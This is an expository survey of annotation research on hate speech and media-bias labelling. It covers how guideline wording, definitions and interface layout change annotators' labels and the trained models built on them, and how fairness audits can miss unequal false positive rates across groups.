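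There is good evidence for the first half of that reply, that verdicts can be inconsistent. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, gave laypeople the text of the German law on incitement to hatred and asked which of 156 invented posts were punishable. The laypeople agreed very little with one another. Others answered narrower questions, such as whether the post refers to a protected group and whether it incites violence, and the researchers worked out the verdict from the answers. These verdicts were more consistent and closer to those of public prosecutors.

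Experts do not always agree either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three people with legal or criminological training judged whether 100 hateful tweets were open to prosecution. Their average kappa was 0.19 under Greek law, 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under British law. One tweet said "Deport them all!" with a hashtag about building a wall. Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive, while the third took the political climate into account and considered the tweet prosecutable.

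But narrower questions don't always have plain factual answers. In a larger dataset by Zufall and colleagues, two laypeople labelling "incites hatred" reached a kappa of only 0.11, against 0.56 for "incites violence". Direct verdicts can also be fairly consistent if annotators have enough guidance. The prosecutors in the first experiment agreed well without any sub-questions. For *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance*, Kums, Meyer and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines after a workshop with prosecutors. Two teams of students and academic staff then assigned comments to groups of criminal offences, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.81 before any discussion. No team worked without the guidelines, so their effect on agreement can't be measured.

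The findings of Zufall and of Balagopalan conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams wanted to reproduce different people's judgement. Laypeople reading a statute are a poor substitute for prosecutors, and factual questions brought their judgements closer to the prosecutors'. Balagopalan's pet code was simple enough for anyone to apply, and factual questions moved the labels away from the verdicts the researchers wanted. The way each rule combines its conditions may also matter. A dog broke the pet code if it had any one of three features, so every doubtful "yes" could create a violation. The German scheme requires both a protected group and a certain kind of attack, so a doubtful "no" on either is enough to clear a post. Balagopalan and colleagues tested only rules where one feature was enough for a violation, so their finding that factual labels are harsher may not hold for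 rules that require several conditions together.

As for prejudice, Balagopalan and colleagues point out that the gap was large for meals and dogs, where bias against a protected group is hardly an issue. They add that apparently factual data can also be biased. They cite COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend but learned from records of who was arrested again rather than who committed another crime. They propose collecting verdicts under conditions designed to limit bias, which they admit is expensive.

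This answers only part of the objection. The results for meals and dogs show that leniency can arise without prejudice, but not that people are equally lenient towards everyone. Suppose that factual labels would lead to 50 of 100 borderline posts being flagged in each of two groups, X and Y. Annotators who know the rule excuse 10 of X's posts and 30 of Y's, so they flag 40 and 20. They are 20 points more lenient on average, about what the study found for dogs, but they have introduced a 20-point gap between the groups. In this example, the factual labels would be harsher but more equal. A developer therefore has to compare the two kinds of label group by group to know which is fairer.

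### Results for affected groups

Röttger and colleagues tested whether guidelines change agreement between annotators. They did not train a model or report results by the group that a post came from or was about. Their kappa of 0.78 does not show that the guidelines were fair across groups, because a rule can itself leave out a group. For example, the Italian law in the study by Korre and colleagues omits gender, so most of the tweets fell outside its scope, though some might be punishable in Greece or Britain.

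Balagopalan and colleagues traced the effect of the question further, through the labels to the model and its false positives, but they report only one preliminary result by group. The predicted violation rates of the factual and normative models differed by 13.48% among comments that mention men and by 14.55% among comments that mention women. The choice of question changed the gap between the two sets of comments by about one percentage point. The paper gives no false positive rates for either set, and a comment that mentions a woman was not necessarily written by or aimed at a woman.

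## How the thing to be labelled is defined

Two teams can ask the same kind of question about the same posts and get different labels because they define the category differently. A new definition may change what counts. For example, a project that records protests may decide to leave out pickets by striking workers, which makes some of the old labels wrong. Or a new definition may explain the same category at greater length, perhaps with two more examples of marches. This shouldn't make old labels wrong, although annotators may understand the longer definition better or stop reading it partway through.

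### Three definitions of linguistic bias

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested changes to the concept being defined separately from changes to the length of its definition. "Bias" in their study means slant in a news article, such as loaded words or missing facts, not a model's unfair treatment of groups. They studied linguistic, gender, political and context bias. Context bias concerns the facts and sources an article includes or leaves out. For each category, they took three concepts from different research traditions and wrote a short and a long definition of each. The short version had one or two sentences and one example, and the long version added some explanation and two more examples.

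The 354 participants, all in the United States, each received one of six definitions, chosen at random, for each of the four kinds of bias. Each person read six articles from a pool of 300. For each article and each kind of bias, they rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that, in their opinion, the article contained that bias. The table gives the average ratings for linguistic bias, with the short and long versions of the definitions combined.

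| An article has linguistic bias if it | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| uses words that nudge readers to like or dislike someone | Police "crushed a mob" instead of "dispersed the crowd" | 3.77 |
| uses grammar that shifts or hides responsibility | Benefits "were cut", with no mention of the minister who cut them | 3.40 |
| uses demeaning or stigmatising labels for people | "Junkies" instead of "people with opioid addiction" | 2.97 |

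All three averages differ significantly. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so participants leaned towards finding linguistic bias under the first definition and towards finding none under the other two. Whether a researcher reports that linguistic bias is common in these articles therefore depends on the definition as well as the articles.

Some gap is expected, because Wessel and colleagues chose concepts that could occur independently. An article can be full of loaded verbs without containing one demeaning label, for example. They also made the definitions within each category as different as they could justify. The 0.80-point gap between the highest and lowest averages therefore shows how much results can differ when teams measure different things under one name. An ordinary edit to a definition would probably produce a smaller gap.

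The effect was much smaller in the other categories. For gender bias, the average rating was 2.33 when the definition concerned who gets quoted and treated as an expert, and about 2.0 when it concerned stereotypes or irrelevant personal details. For political and context bias, the average ratings for any two definitions did not differ by much more than 0.2 points. The choice of concept explained 4.4% of the variation in ratings for linguistic bias, 1.1% for gender bias and less than 0.5% for each of the other two.

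### Longer versions of the same definition

In three of the four categories, people given long definitions gave about the same ratings as people given short ones. In the fourth, linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.50 with long definitions and 3.24 with short ones. That difference is about a third of the largest gap between any two concepts.

Even this difference may not be due to length alone. The long definition of demeaning labels uses the phrase "This also covers" to add labels that reduce a person to one negative trait. Some readers of the short version might not have counted those. This is only a guess, however, because the long definition of omitted facts has the same phrase, and length made no significant difference for context bias.

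Wessel and colleagues suggest that people quickly form a working idea of what a definition means and fit any further explanation into it. Participants rated the long definitions no clearer than the short ones, and agreed with each other only slightly more when given a long one. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can be read much like kappa but also works for scales, was 0.40 for long definitions and 0.35 for short ones.

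### Disagreement under a single definition

Those figures are low, and in some categories agreement was close to chance. Among articles that several people had rated under the same definition, alpha was 0.56 for political bias but 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. Across all categories, two people using the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average. Changing the annotator could therefore move an article's rating more than changing the definition. But averaging many annotators' ratings tends to cancel out the differences between individuals, while the effect of the definition remains because they all share it.

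The wording of the question may have contributed to the disagreement, because "in my opinion" encourages personal views, as in descriptive annotation, while the definition sets a common standard, as in prescriptive annotation. If participants had been told to apply the definition regardless of their own views, they might have agreed more, and the three concepts might have produced larger differences.

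For linguistic, gender and political bias, the choice of definition mattered most for articles with average ratings between 3 and 4. This is partly because an article that averages 1.2 across all definitions can't have a high average under any of them, whereas one that averages 3.5 could average higher under some definitions and lower under others. That can't fully explain the pattern, though, since context bias didn't show it. If a team turns ratings into yes-or-no labels, articles near the middle are also the most likely to get a different label when the definition changes.

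Wessel and colleagues tested only how the guidelines affected the labels. They did not train a classifier on the ratings or compare affected groups, so it is unknown whether a model would learn the 0.80-point difference or whether its errors would affect some groups more than others.

### The same definitions in language models

Wessel and colleagues also gave the articles and definitions to four language models, which produced 28,800 ratings. The table shows the largest difference between the average ratings for any two concepts. The paper has a small discrepancy in the figure for people and linguistic bias, which is 0.84 rather than 0.80.

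| Who gave the ratings | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The models' shifts were roughly 1.3 to 4 times as large as the human ones, except for Llama on gender bias. Llama gave nearly every article the lowest possible rating for gender bias under all three concepts, so its ratings hardly varied with the definition.

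Longer definitions again affected ratings less than different concepts did, but the direction of the effect varied. For context bias, longer definitions raised Qwen's ratings and lowered Llama's. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it could not be used to tell when a rating depended on the definition.

Wessel and colleagues think that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, which blurs the differences between definitions, while models follow the text more literally. Another possible reason is that some people forgot the details of the definitions. A model received one definition with each article, but people had to remember four and click to see one again, which they did about 21% of the time for linguistic and context bias and 6.5% for the other two.

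In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to the content of a definition or would react as strongly to any new wording. They gave three newer models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) competing definitions of six concepts, and also paraphrases that kept a definition's rules the same. The models could label a text as included, excluded or impossible to decide. The table shows the average share of texts that changed label, as a range across the three models.

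| Concept | Different definition | Paraphrase of the same definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

For every concept and model, a different definition changed more labels than a paraphrase did. The highest figures for fake news are unreliable, because the texts lacked the facts the definitions required and Claude gave whole batches the same label.

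The low figures for hate speech mostly reflect the sample. Mamaev and colleagues drew those texts at random, and no definition led any model to label more than 3.3% of them as hate speech. For Gemma, the share ranged from 0.3% to 2.8% depending on the definition, or from about 2 to about 17 posts in a sample of 600. The choice of definition therefore changed few labels overall but a large part of the category that a hate speech classifier would have to learn. The protest and assassination texts included many grey-zone cases by design, which probably raised their figures.

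Changing a single clause sometimes reversed a label. All three models labelled a demonstration by about a dozen people outside a high school as a protest when the definition required at least three participants, but not when it required at least 50. The pickets in the opening example come from a real revision by the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States. The 2024 edition of its guidelines excluded strikes and strikers' pickets. Switching from the 2021 edition to the 2024 edition lowered the share of texts labelled as protests by 7.3 percentage points for Gemma, 8.5 for Qwen and 1.7 for Claude. Someone comparing counts made under the two editions could mistake the change in the guidelines for a decline in protest.

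### A definition that did not make people agree

Giving annotators the same definition of hate speech, rather than leaving each to use their own, did not consistently improve agreement in an early experiment. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 internet users. They randomly assigned 25 to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 to see no definition. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions.

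Participants who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. They also called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, compared with 40.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Those who saw the definition gave the same answer to both questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. The definition was a platform's rule about what users may not post, so many of them probably took "hate speech" and "should be banned" to mean the same thing.

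The study was small and could have missed a modest gain in agreement. It doesn't show that definitions make annotators more consistent, although *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) cites it for that claim.

Twitter's definition prohibited threats and direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, national origin or religion, but it did not explain what an attack was, and its list did not mention refugees. Ross and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that refugees "will live off our money". Two people could read the definition carefully and still disagree about whether it prohibits that statement. The researchers concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions.

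### When more detail could help

Wessel and colleagues found that more detail in the guidelines made little difference, while Röttger and colleagues found much higher agreement with detailed guidelines than with a one-sentence definition (a kappa of 0.78 versus 0.15). The explanation may be that detail matters when it settles borderline items, but neither study tested this.

Detailed guidelines seem to help annotators agree when they settle cases that would otherwise be disputed, and the materials in both studies fit this explanation well. Röttger and colleagues used only posts that had split earlier annotators, so the detailed criteria could settle a disagreement on every post. Wessel and colleagues left edge cases and negative examples out of their long definitions because including them might have changed the concept. Suppose an article quotes a politician who calls people "junkies". Neither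 the short nor the long definition of demeaning labels specifies whether a quotation counts. Two more examples of insulting words won't help annotators agree on this case, but a short rule excluding labels inside quotations would.

*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) describes a parallel from survey research, an earlier laboratory study in which people answered questions about fictional situations, such as whether Pat had more than one job. They answered accurately with or without the interviewer's help if Pat babysat for one family, but if Pat babysat for several, they often got it wrong unless the interviewer could explain the official rule, which counts this as one job.

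Conrad and Schober then tried the method on 227 people at home. In ordinary interviews, 57% of the purchases people reported fitted the official definitions. When interviewers could clarify the questions, 95% did. Written detail might help annotators less, because they have to find the relevant part of a long document themselves, whereas the interviewers could offer the relevant part of a definition when someone needed it.

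Melis and colleagues built hate speech definitions from separate elements and tested them on three small language models. Extra detail about the basic elements had no consistent effect. On HateCheck, a set of constructed test posts, as definitions got longer, scores fell for Mistral, rose for Flan-T5 and did not clearly change for Llama-3. Clauses about particular kinds of post had a more predictable effect. With no definition, Mistral misclassified 34.8% of the harmless posts that superficially resemble hate speech. With a definition that stated what does not count as hate speech, it misclassified 23.3%, and with one that instead explained that hate can be implicit, it misclassified 28.4%.

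In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for disputed cases by having six language models label lines from tutoring sessions with an early set of guidelines. Experts then labelled lines on which the models disagreed and explained their choices, and a language model used their reasons to revise the guidelines. Models using the revised guidelines matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for guidelines that experts had revised by hand over six months. Two automatic methods that rewrote the guidelines without expert rulings did worse than the early version. Adding text was evidently not enough, but the study didn't control for length, so the rulings on disputed cases may not explain the whole difference.

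Röttger's and Wessel's experiments also differ in ways unrelated to borderline items. Röttger's group with detailed guidelines was told to disregard personal feelings, while Wessel's participants gave their opinions. Röttger's study used a yes-or-no label and was mainly about agreement, while Wessel's used a six-point scale and was mainly about averages. To test the interpretation, researchers would have to compare two guidelines of equal length, one with rules for borderline items and one with further explanation of the clear cases.

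It is also hard to tell whether a rule for borderline items explains a category or changes it. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) treat a new rule as a clarification if the existing definition already implies how to label the item. Otherwise, the rule is a new criterion, and the team has to decide what it wants to measure. Tai and Li made only clarifications to two published sets of guidelines, and in both cases a language model made fewer of the targeted errors on new texts.

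Annotators sometimes agree on how to label borderline items without writing the rules down. Tai and Li describe guidelines for labelling political statements. Trained coders had reached an alpha of 0.78 with them, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably worked out some of its rules in training and discussion, so outsiders could not read or challenge them.

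The definition of hate speech in annotation guidelines can decide which groups are protected. Suppose 40 borderline posts in a dataset attack refugees. Annotators may label all 40 as hate speech if the guidelines list refugees as a protected group, and none if the guidelines exclude them. A model trained on labels that exclude refugees would learn to let such attacks through, however well the annotators agreed.

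## How changed labels alter a trained model and its errors by group

Changed labels affect the people whose posts a model classifies only if the trained model behaves differently. Training can dilute a change, because a model fits patterns across thousands of examples and a few odd labels have little influence on it. Training can also extend a change to posts that no annotator saw.

Kern and colleagues are among the few researchers who have studied how changes in labels affect the trained model. They introduced the term annotation sensitivity for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. Their experiment varied the layout and order of the questions, but not the wording.

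### Five layouts, one set of definitions

The 3,000 tweets came from a collection of 25,000 that another team had already labelled. Kern and colleagues chose them to include many on which the earlier annotators had disagreed. They then randomly assigned the 917 annotators to five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
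|---|---|---|
| A: both labels and "neither" on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 7.4 percentage points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech. The single screen produced the lowest rate for both. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them think harder about the difference. In layouts D and E, annotators used each label less often when it came in the second pass, perhaps because they were tired by then. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues regret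 not including a sixth version that reversed the order of the options in layout A.

They also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts. Agreement between pairs of layouts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. The layouts account for only part of the disagreement, because two panels of three annotators would often reach different majorities even with the same layout. They did not run any layout twice, so the size of that part is unknown. The overall rates are firmer evidence, because each is based on about 9,000 labels from randomly assigned annotators.

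### What the models learned

For each layout, Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They tested every model on labels from all five layouts. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a model predicts correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. No model could score perfectly, because the test data kept all three labels for each tweet, and a single prediction can't match all three when annotators split two to one.

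On the combined test labels, the models for offensive language scored between 0.772 (trained on layout A) and 0.802 (layout C). The models for hate speech scored between 0.681 (layout C) and 0.704 (layout B). So the choice of layout for the training data changed the scores by two or three points.

The layout used to collect the test labels also affected scores, and not every model did best on labels from its own layout. Models for offensive language got below-average scores on labels from layout A, while models for hate speech got their highest scores on them. A developer who tested a model on only one layout would therefore have judged it differently depending on which layout they used.

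The predictions show more clearly that the models picked up some of the layout effect in training. The table gives the agreement (alpha) between models trained on different layouts.

| Pair of models | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Layout A and any other | 0.68–0.75 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Any two of B, C, D and E | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.81 |

For offensive language, the model trained on the single-screen labels differed from the other four, which largely agreed with one another. For hate speech, no layout stood out. The hate speech models also agreed with each other much more than the majority labels did, although the two comparisons cover different sets of tweets. Training seems to have averaged out much of the disagreement between small panels.

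The study therefore shows that a change in the annotation instrument can affect the labels and the model trained on them, but Kern and colleagues did not compare errors across affected groups. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had language models label the same tweets. They warn that using one fixed instrument for everyone protects comparisons between groups only if its effect is the same for each group.

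### How the same shift produces unequal error rates

A guideline can apply the same rule to every post and still raise one group's false positive rate more than another's. In a hypothetical example, groups X and Y have each written 1,000 acceptable posts. Under a strict wording, which reserves the label "offensive" for clear cases, annotators wrongly flag 50 posts from each group. Under a looser wording, they flag those same posts plus 50 borderline posts from X and 200 from Y.

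| Wording | Flagged posts from X | False positive rate, X | Flagged posts from Y | False positive rate, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| Looser | 100 | 10% | 250 | 25% |

The annotators in this example apply the same threshold to everyone, without prejudice against Y, but Y has more acceptable posts close to that threshold. Its members might swear more among friends, or quote insults to complain about them.

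The general rule is easiest to see if each post has a score for how offensive annotators find it, and the guidelines set the cut-off. When the cut-off falls from *c*₁ to *c*₂, a group's false positive rate rises by

the share of its acceptable posts with scores between *c*₂ and *c*₁.

That share is 5% for X and 20% for Y, so the gap between them grows by 15 percentage points. The team could not have predicted this from the results under the strict wording, because both groups started at 5%. A team can find out only by looking at the posts near the line or trying the second wording.

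The model's error rates may differ from the annotators'. If the model learns to flag only half of the additional borderline posts, the false positive rates are 7.5% for X and 15% for Y. If it instead learns to associate certain features of Y's dialect with the label, it may flag posts that the annotators would not have flagged, and Y's rate could exceed 25%.

Real groups may be distributed this unevenly around the line. *How AI Fails* (2025), a small demonstration of dialect bias, compares a toxicity model's scores for posts in AAE and in standard American English. The standard English scores cluster near zero, while the AAE scores are more spread out and tend to be higher, so moving a cut-off would affect the two sets of posts differently. But these scores came from a trained model, so they may already reflect biased labels, and they don't measure how annotators would rate the posts.

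Balagopalan and colleagues found a change of about one percentage point between comments that mention men and comments that mention women. This is the one relevant experimental figure, and it is much smaller than the gap in the invented example.

### When a wording changes how annotators read one group

In the example above, the annotators rank the posts in the same order under both wordings and change only the threshold for flagging them. A new wording could also change the order. Suppose revised guidelines list an "aggressive tone" as a sign of abuse. Annotators who don't know AAE may hear aggression in ordinary emphatic phrases and flag posts they would previously have considered clearly not abusive. The false positive rate for AAE speakers would rise even if they had written no more borderline posts than anyone else.

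In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and colleagues compared three annotation instructions by labeling 100 texts from each of three existing datasets themselves. Under the "strict" instruction, they called a text offensive if it contained any word they found offensive. Under the "relaxed" one, they judged the text as a whole, regardless of who wrote it. Under the third, they judged it as if the writer belonged to the group it was about.

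Of the 100 texts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, annotators called 40 offensive under the strict instruction, 51 under the relaxed one and 46 when they imagined a writer from the group. The strict and relaxed labels differed on 41 texts, many more than the net increase of 11 suggests. A rule about words catches swearing but misses jokes that demean a group in polite language. Arhin and colleagues give an example of a text that is easy to label by its words, a post by someone fed up with a date who only ever suggests coming over. It contains swearing and a form of the n-word, but it reads as a complaint about dating. Speakers who use such words casually would get many more "offensive" labels under the strict instruction than under one about the meaning of the whole post.

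Imagining a writer from the group made less difference. Compared with the relaxed instruction, it changed four labels in this dataset, three in the second and none in the third. The samples were tiny, and the same people gave all three kinds of label, so they may have kept their answers consistent. Arhin and colleagues did not train a model on the new labels or compare writers from different groups.

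The remedy depends on which process is at work. If Y has more borderline posts, a team can raise the cut-off or write a rule for those posts. If annotators misread Y's language, a higher cut-off will spare some posts but leave the posts in the wrong order, so the annotators need information about the language. Sap and colleagues (2019) tested that remedy by telling annotators about a tweet's likely dialect.

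Researchers can test whether a model treats groups differently by keeping the text the same and changing only the group. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, using four language models and 421 sentence templates from HateCheck. Each template named one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. In the full benchmark, the models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than about others. Most of that gap disappeared when the sentences were identical, because it came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes for only some of the groups.

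Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They tended to describe a sentence about "women like you" as dislike of one individual, but the same words about trans people as an attack on a group. Adding the benchmark's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

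Wang and Song used existing models and grouped sentences by whom they target rather than by who wrote them, so their results don't show that annotation guidelines cause either kind of gap. A team could use the same method to test guidelines by having annotators label the same message in two dialects under each wording of the guidelines, then checking whether the difference in labels between the dialects changes.

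### Why the audit can miss the problem

Suppose a developer trains a model on the looser labels from the invented example, and the model learns them perfectly. It has no false positives in either group when tested against labels from the same guidelines, so it looks fair even though it flags 100 acceptable posts from X and 250 from Y.

The table shows how the result depends on the labels in the test, although the model and its decisions stay the same.

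| Standard used in the test | False positive rate, X | False positive rate, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the looser wording | 0% | 0% |
| Labels from the strict wording | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| The agreed standard of what is acceptable | 10% | 25% |

Testing the model against labels from the strict wording reveals most of the gap but still understates the error rates. In each group, these labels contain 50 mistakes that the model also makes, so those errors are counted as correct.

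A better model can also look worse if the developer trains it on the strict labels and tests it on the looser ones. It then appears to miss 50 offensive posts from X and 200 from Y. An obvious response would be to make it flag more of Y's posts, all of which are acceptable.

Models don't learn their labels perfectly, and in Kern's experiment they had no advantage on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels. How much an audit misses probably depends on how consistent the annotators' mistakes are. If annotators apply a flawed rule erratically, a model will learn it badly and some of the errors will show up in the test, but the model can learn the rule well if they all apply it the same way. Guidelines that produce high agreement could therefore make an unfair rule harder to detect than vague guidelines would, though no study seems to have tested this.

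The problem is familiar from criminal justice, where tools such as COMPAS learn from records of new arrests rather than new offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) studied such tools in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. Surveys suggest that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. A tool that looks fair when evaluated on arrests may therefore be unfair as a predictor of crime.

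Fogliato and colleagues worked out how wrong the records would have to be to change an audit's conclusion. In one scenario, they assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but missed reoffending by 12% of white defendants, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The gaps in error rates would then be smaller or larger than the recorded gaps, depending on whether COMPAS had rated those white defendants high or low risk. In most cases, they were larger.

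The same kind of calculation works for annotation guidelines. Suppose that the test labels count *N* of a group's posts as acceptable, and the model flags *F* of them. If another *m* posts have the label "offensive" but are really acceptable, the true false positive rate is somewhere between

*F* / (*N* + *m*) and (*F* + *m*) / (*N* + *m*).

The true rate is at the lower end of its range if the model flags none of the *m* posts and at the upper end if it flags them all. In the test on looser labels, group Y has *N* = 750, *F* = 0 and *m* = 250, so the audit's 0% is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 25%. An auditor seldom knows *m*, but can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the result and judge whether that many mistakes are plausible.

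Auditors often skip this question. Common fairness criteria, such as equal false positive rates, rely on "true" labels, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers about these criteria often admit the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. Chew and colleagues cite other work showing that an assessment can mislead when its target is an error-prone stand-in for the real outcome. Forcing a model to meet a fairness criterion on such labels doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In the invented example, it would change nothing because the model already meets the criterion. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that enforcing equality can do harm when label error rates differ by group.

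### A standard from outside the guidelines

A fairness audit therefore needs test labels that are justified independently of the training labels. This is easy to arrange in simulations, but only because researchers introduce the label errors themselves and can keep them out of the test set. For *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), researchers flipped some of a minority group's positive labels in the training data and left the test data unchanged. Many methods designed to make classifiers fair were vulnerable to these errors. A classifier trained on correct labels could be both more accurate and fairer than a "fair" one trained on the biased labels.

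Outside a simulation, someone has to decide which posts are acceptable and justify the decision. A platform could have people who know the dialect review the borderline posts, or have its policy writers rule on them. Such reviews are expensive, but they can focus on the posts whose label changes between two wordings, which are 250 of the 2,000 posts in the invented example. Reviewing only those posts would miss the 50 in each group that annotators wrongly flag under both wordings, so the review should also include a random sample of the rest.

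Some methods look for biased labels without a trusted set of clean labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes one for medical images, where annotators may outline a lesion less accurately for some patients than for others. The method relies on errors standing out from the patterns a model finds in the images. It can flag possible bias but doesn't estimate the error rate, and a small set of clean labels gives more direct confirmation. Such a method would probably struggle to detect the effects of guideline wording, because if every annotator flags the same sort of harmless post, those labels form a regular pattern and don't stand out.

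A published benchmark such as HateCheck is not a neutral standard either, because the labels its creators fixed in advance follow a definition of hate speech. Wang and Song found that all four models made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as one would expect if their errors were independent. In many of these shared errors, the models classified abuse of individuals as hate speech and the benchmark did not. Someone who thinks such abuse should count as hate speech would say that the benchmark was wrong.

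### Rewording the test

The sentences in a fairness test can affect its result as much as the labels do. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* by rewording two benchmarks for stereotypes about gender and occupation. They did not vary annotation guidelines or retrain any model.

One of the benchmarks, WinoGender, has sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one, an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay punctually from now on, and a model has to decide whether "he" is the engineer or the client. The bias score is the percentage of sentences in which the model's answer changes when "she" replaces "he". On the original sentences, the large version of a model called UnifiedQA was slightly less biased than the smaller base version, scoring 15.41% against 16.66%. When the researchers added a description after the occupation, as in "the engineer, who was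 cruel", the large version became much more biased than the base version, scoring 25.45% against 15.57%.

The other benchmark, BiasNLI, measures the percentage of sentence pairs that a model judges neutral. Neutral is the correct label because, for example, "the doctor bought a bagel" does not indicate whether a man bought one. Adding "did not" to both sentences lowered one older model's score from 41.64 to 13.40 and raised a RoBERTa model's score from 15.25 to 20.04, which reversed their ranking.

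Selvam and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure other weaknesses along with social bias. A model that tends to link "she" to the nearest noun will seem biased about engineers. However, some of their edits changed more than the phrasing. In the version with synonyms, a patient who had to floss to avoid gum disease now had to brush to avoid cavities. Small differences in that version also reflect only a few sentences. SpanBERT's score rose from 5.83% to 7.92%, about five more changed answers among 240 pairs.

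Later tests on newer models support the general point but find a smaller effect on rankings. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings of the question. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the combinations of model and stereotype, and each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Turning the same stereotypes into different kinds of task changed the ranking more, reversing the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

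Some of the changed answers had nothing to do with wording. When Gan and colleagues sent an identical question three times, 6.3% of the answers changed, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. In studies without this control, including that of Selvam and colleagues, some of the changes attributed to wording may therefore have occurred anyway if the models tested can give different answers to the same input.

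The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from a bias benchmark in five controlled ways, including a formal style and AAE. The nine models they tested responded unevenly to the different types, and some of these responses didn't show up under free paraphrasing. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats AAE speakers therefore can't rely on a mixed set of paraphrases.

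Using many wordings makes bias scores more reliable. Gan and colleagues compared ways of choosing 200 questions per model. The bias score differed from the score for all 360 templates by an average of 10.63 points when the questions used a single template, and by 1.86 points when they were drawn at random from the whole set.

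## When annotator groups read the same guidelines differently

An overall change in labels doesn't show whether new guideline wording affected annotator groups differently. Suppose a team with equal numbers of liberal and conservative annotators rewrites its definition of an argument, and the share of sentences they label as arguments falls from 60% to 50%. If both groups went from 60% to 50%, the new wording changed the labels but opened no gap between the groups. If liberals went from 60% to 40% while conservatives stayed at 60%, the overall drop is the same, but the labels now depend on how many annotators the team hires from each group.

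Statisticians call the second case an interaction between the guideline and the annotator group. If *L*₁ and *C*₁ are the positive rates of liberals and conservatives under the old guideline, and *L*₂ and *C*₂ are their rates under the new one, the size of the interaction is

(*C*₂ − *L*₂) − (*C*₁ − *L*₁).

This is zero in the first case and 20 percentage points in the second.

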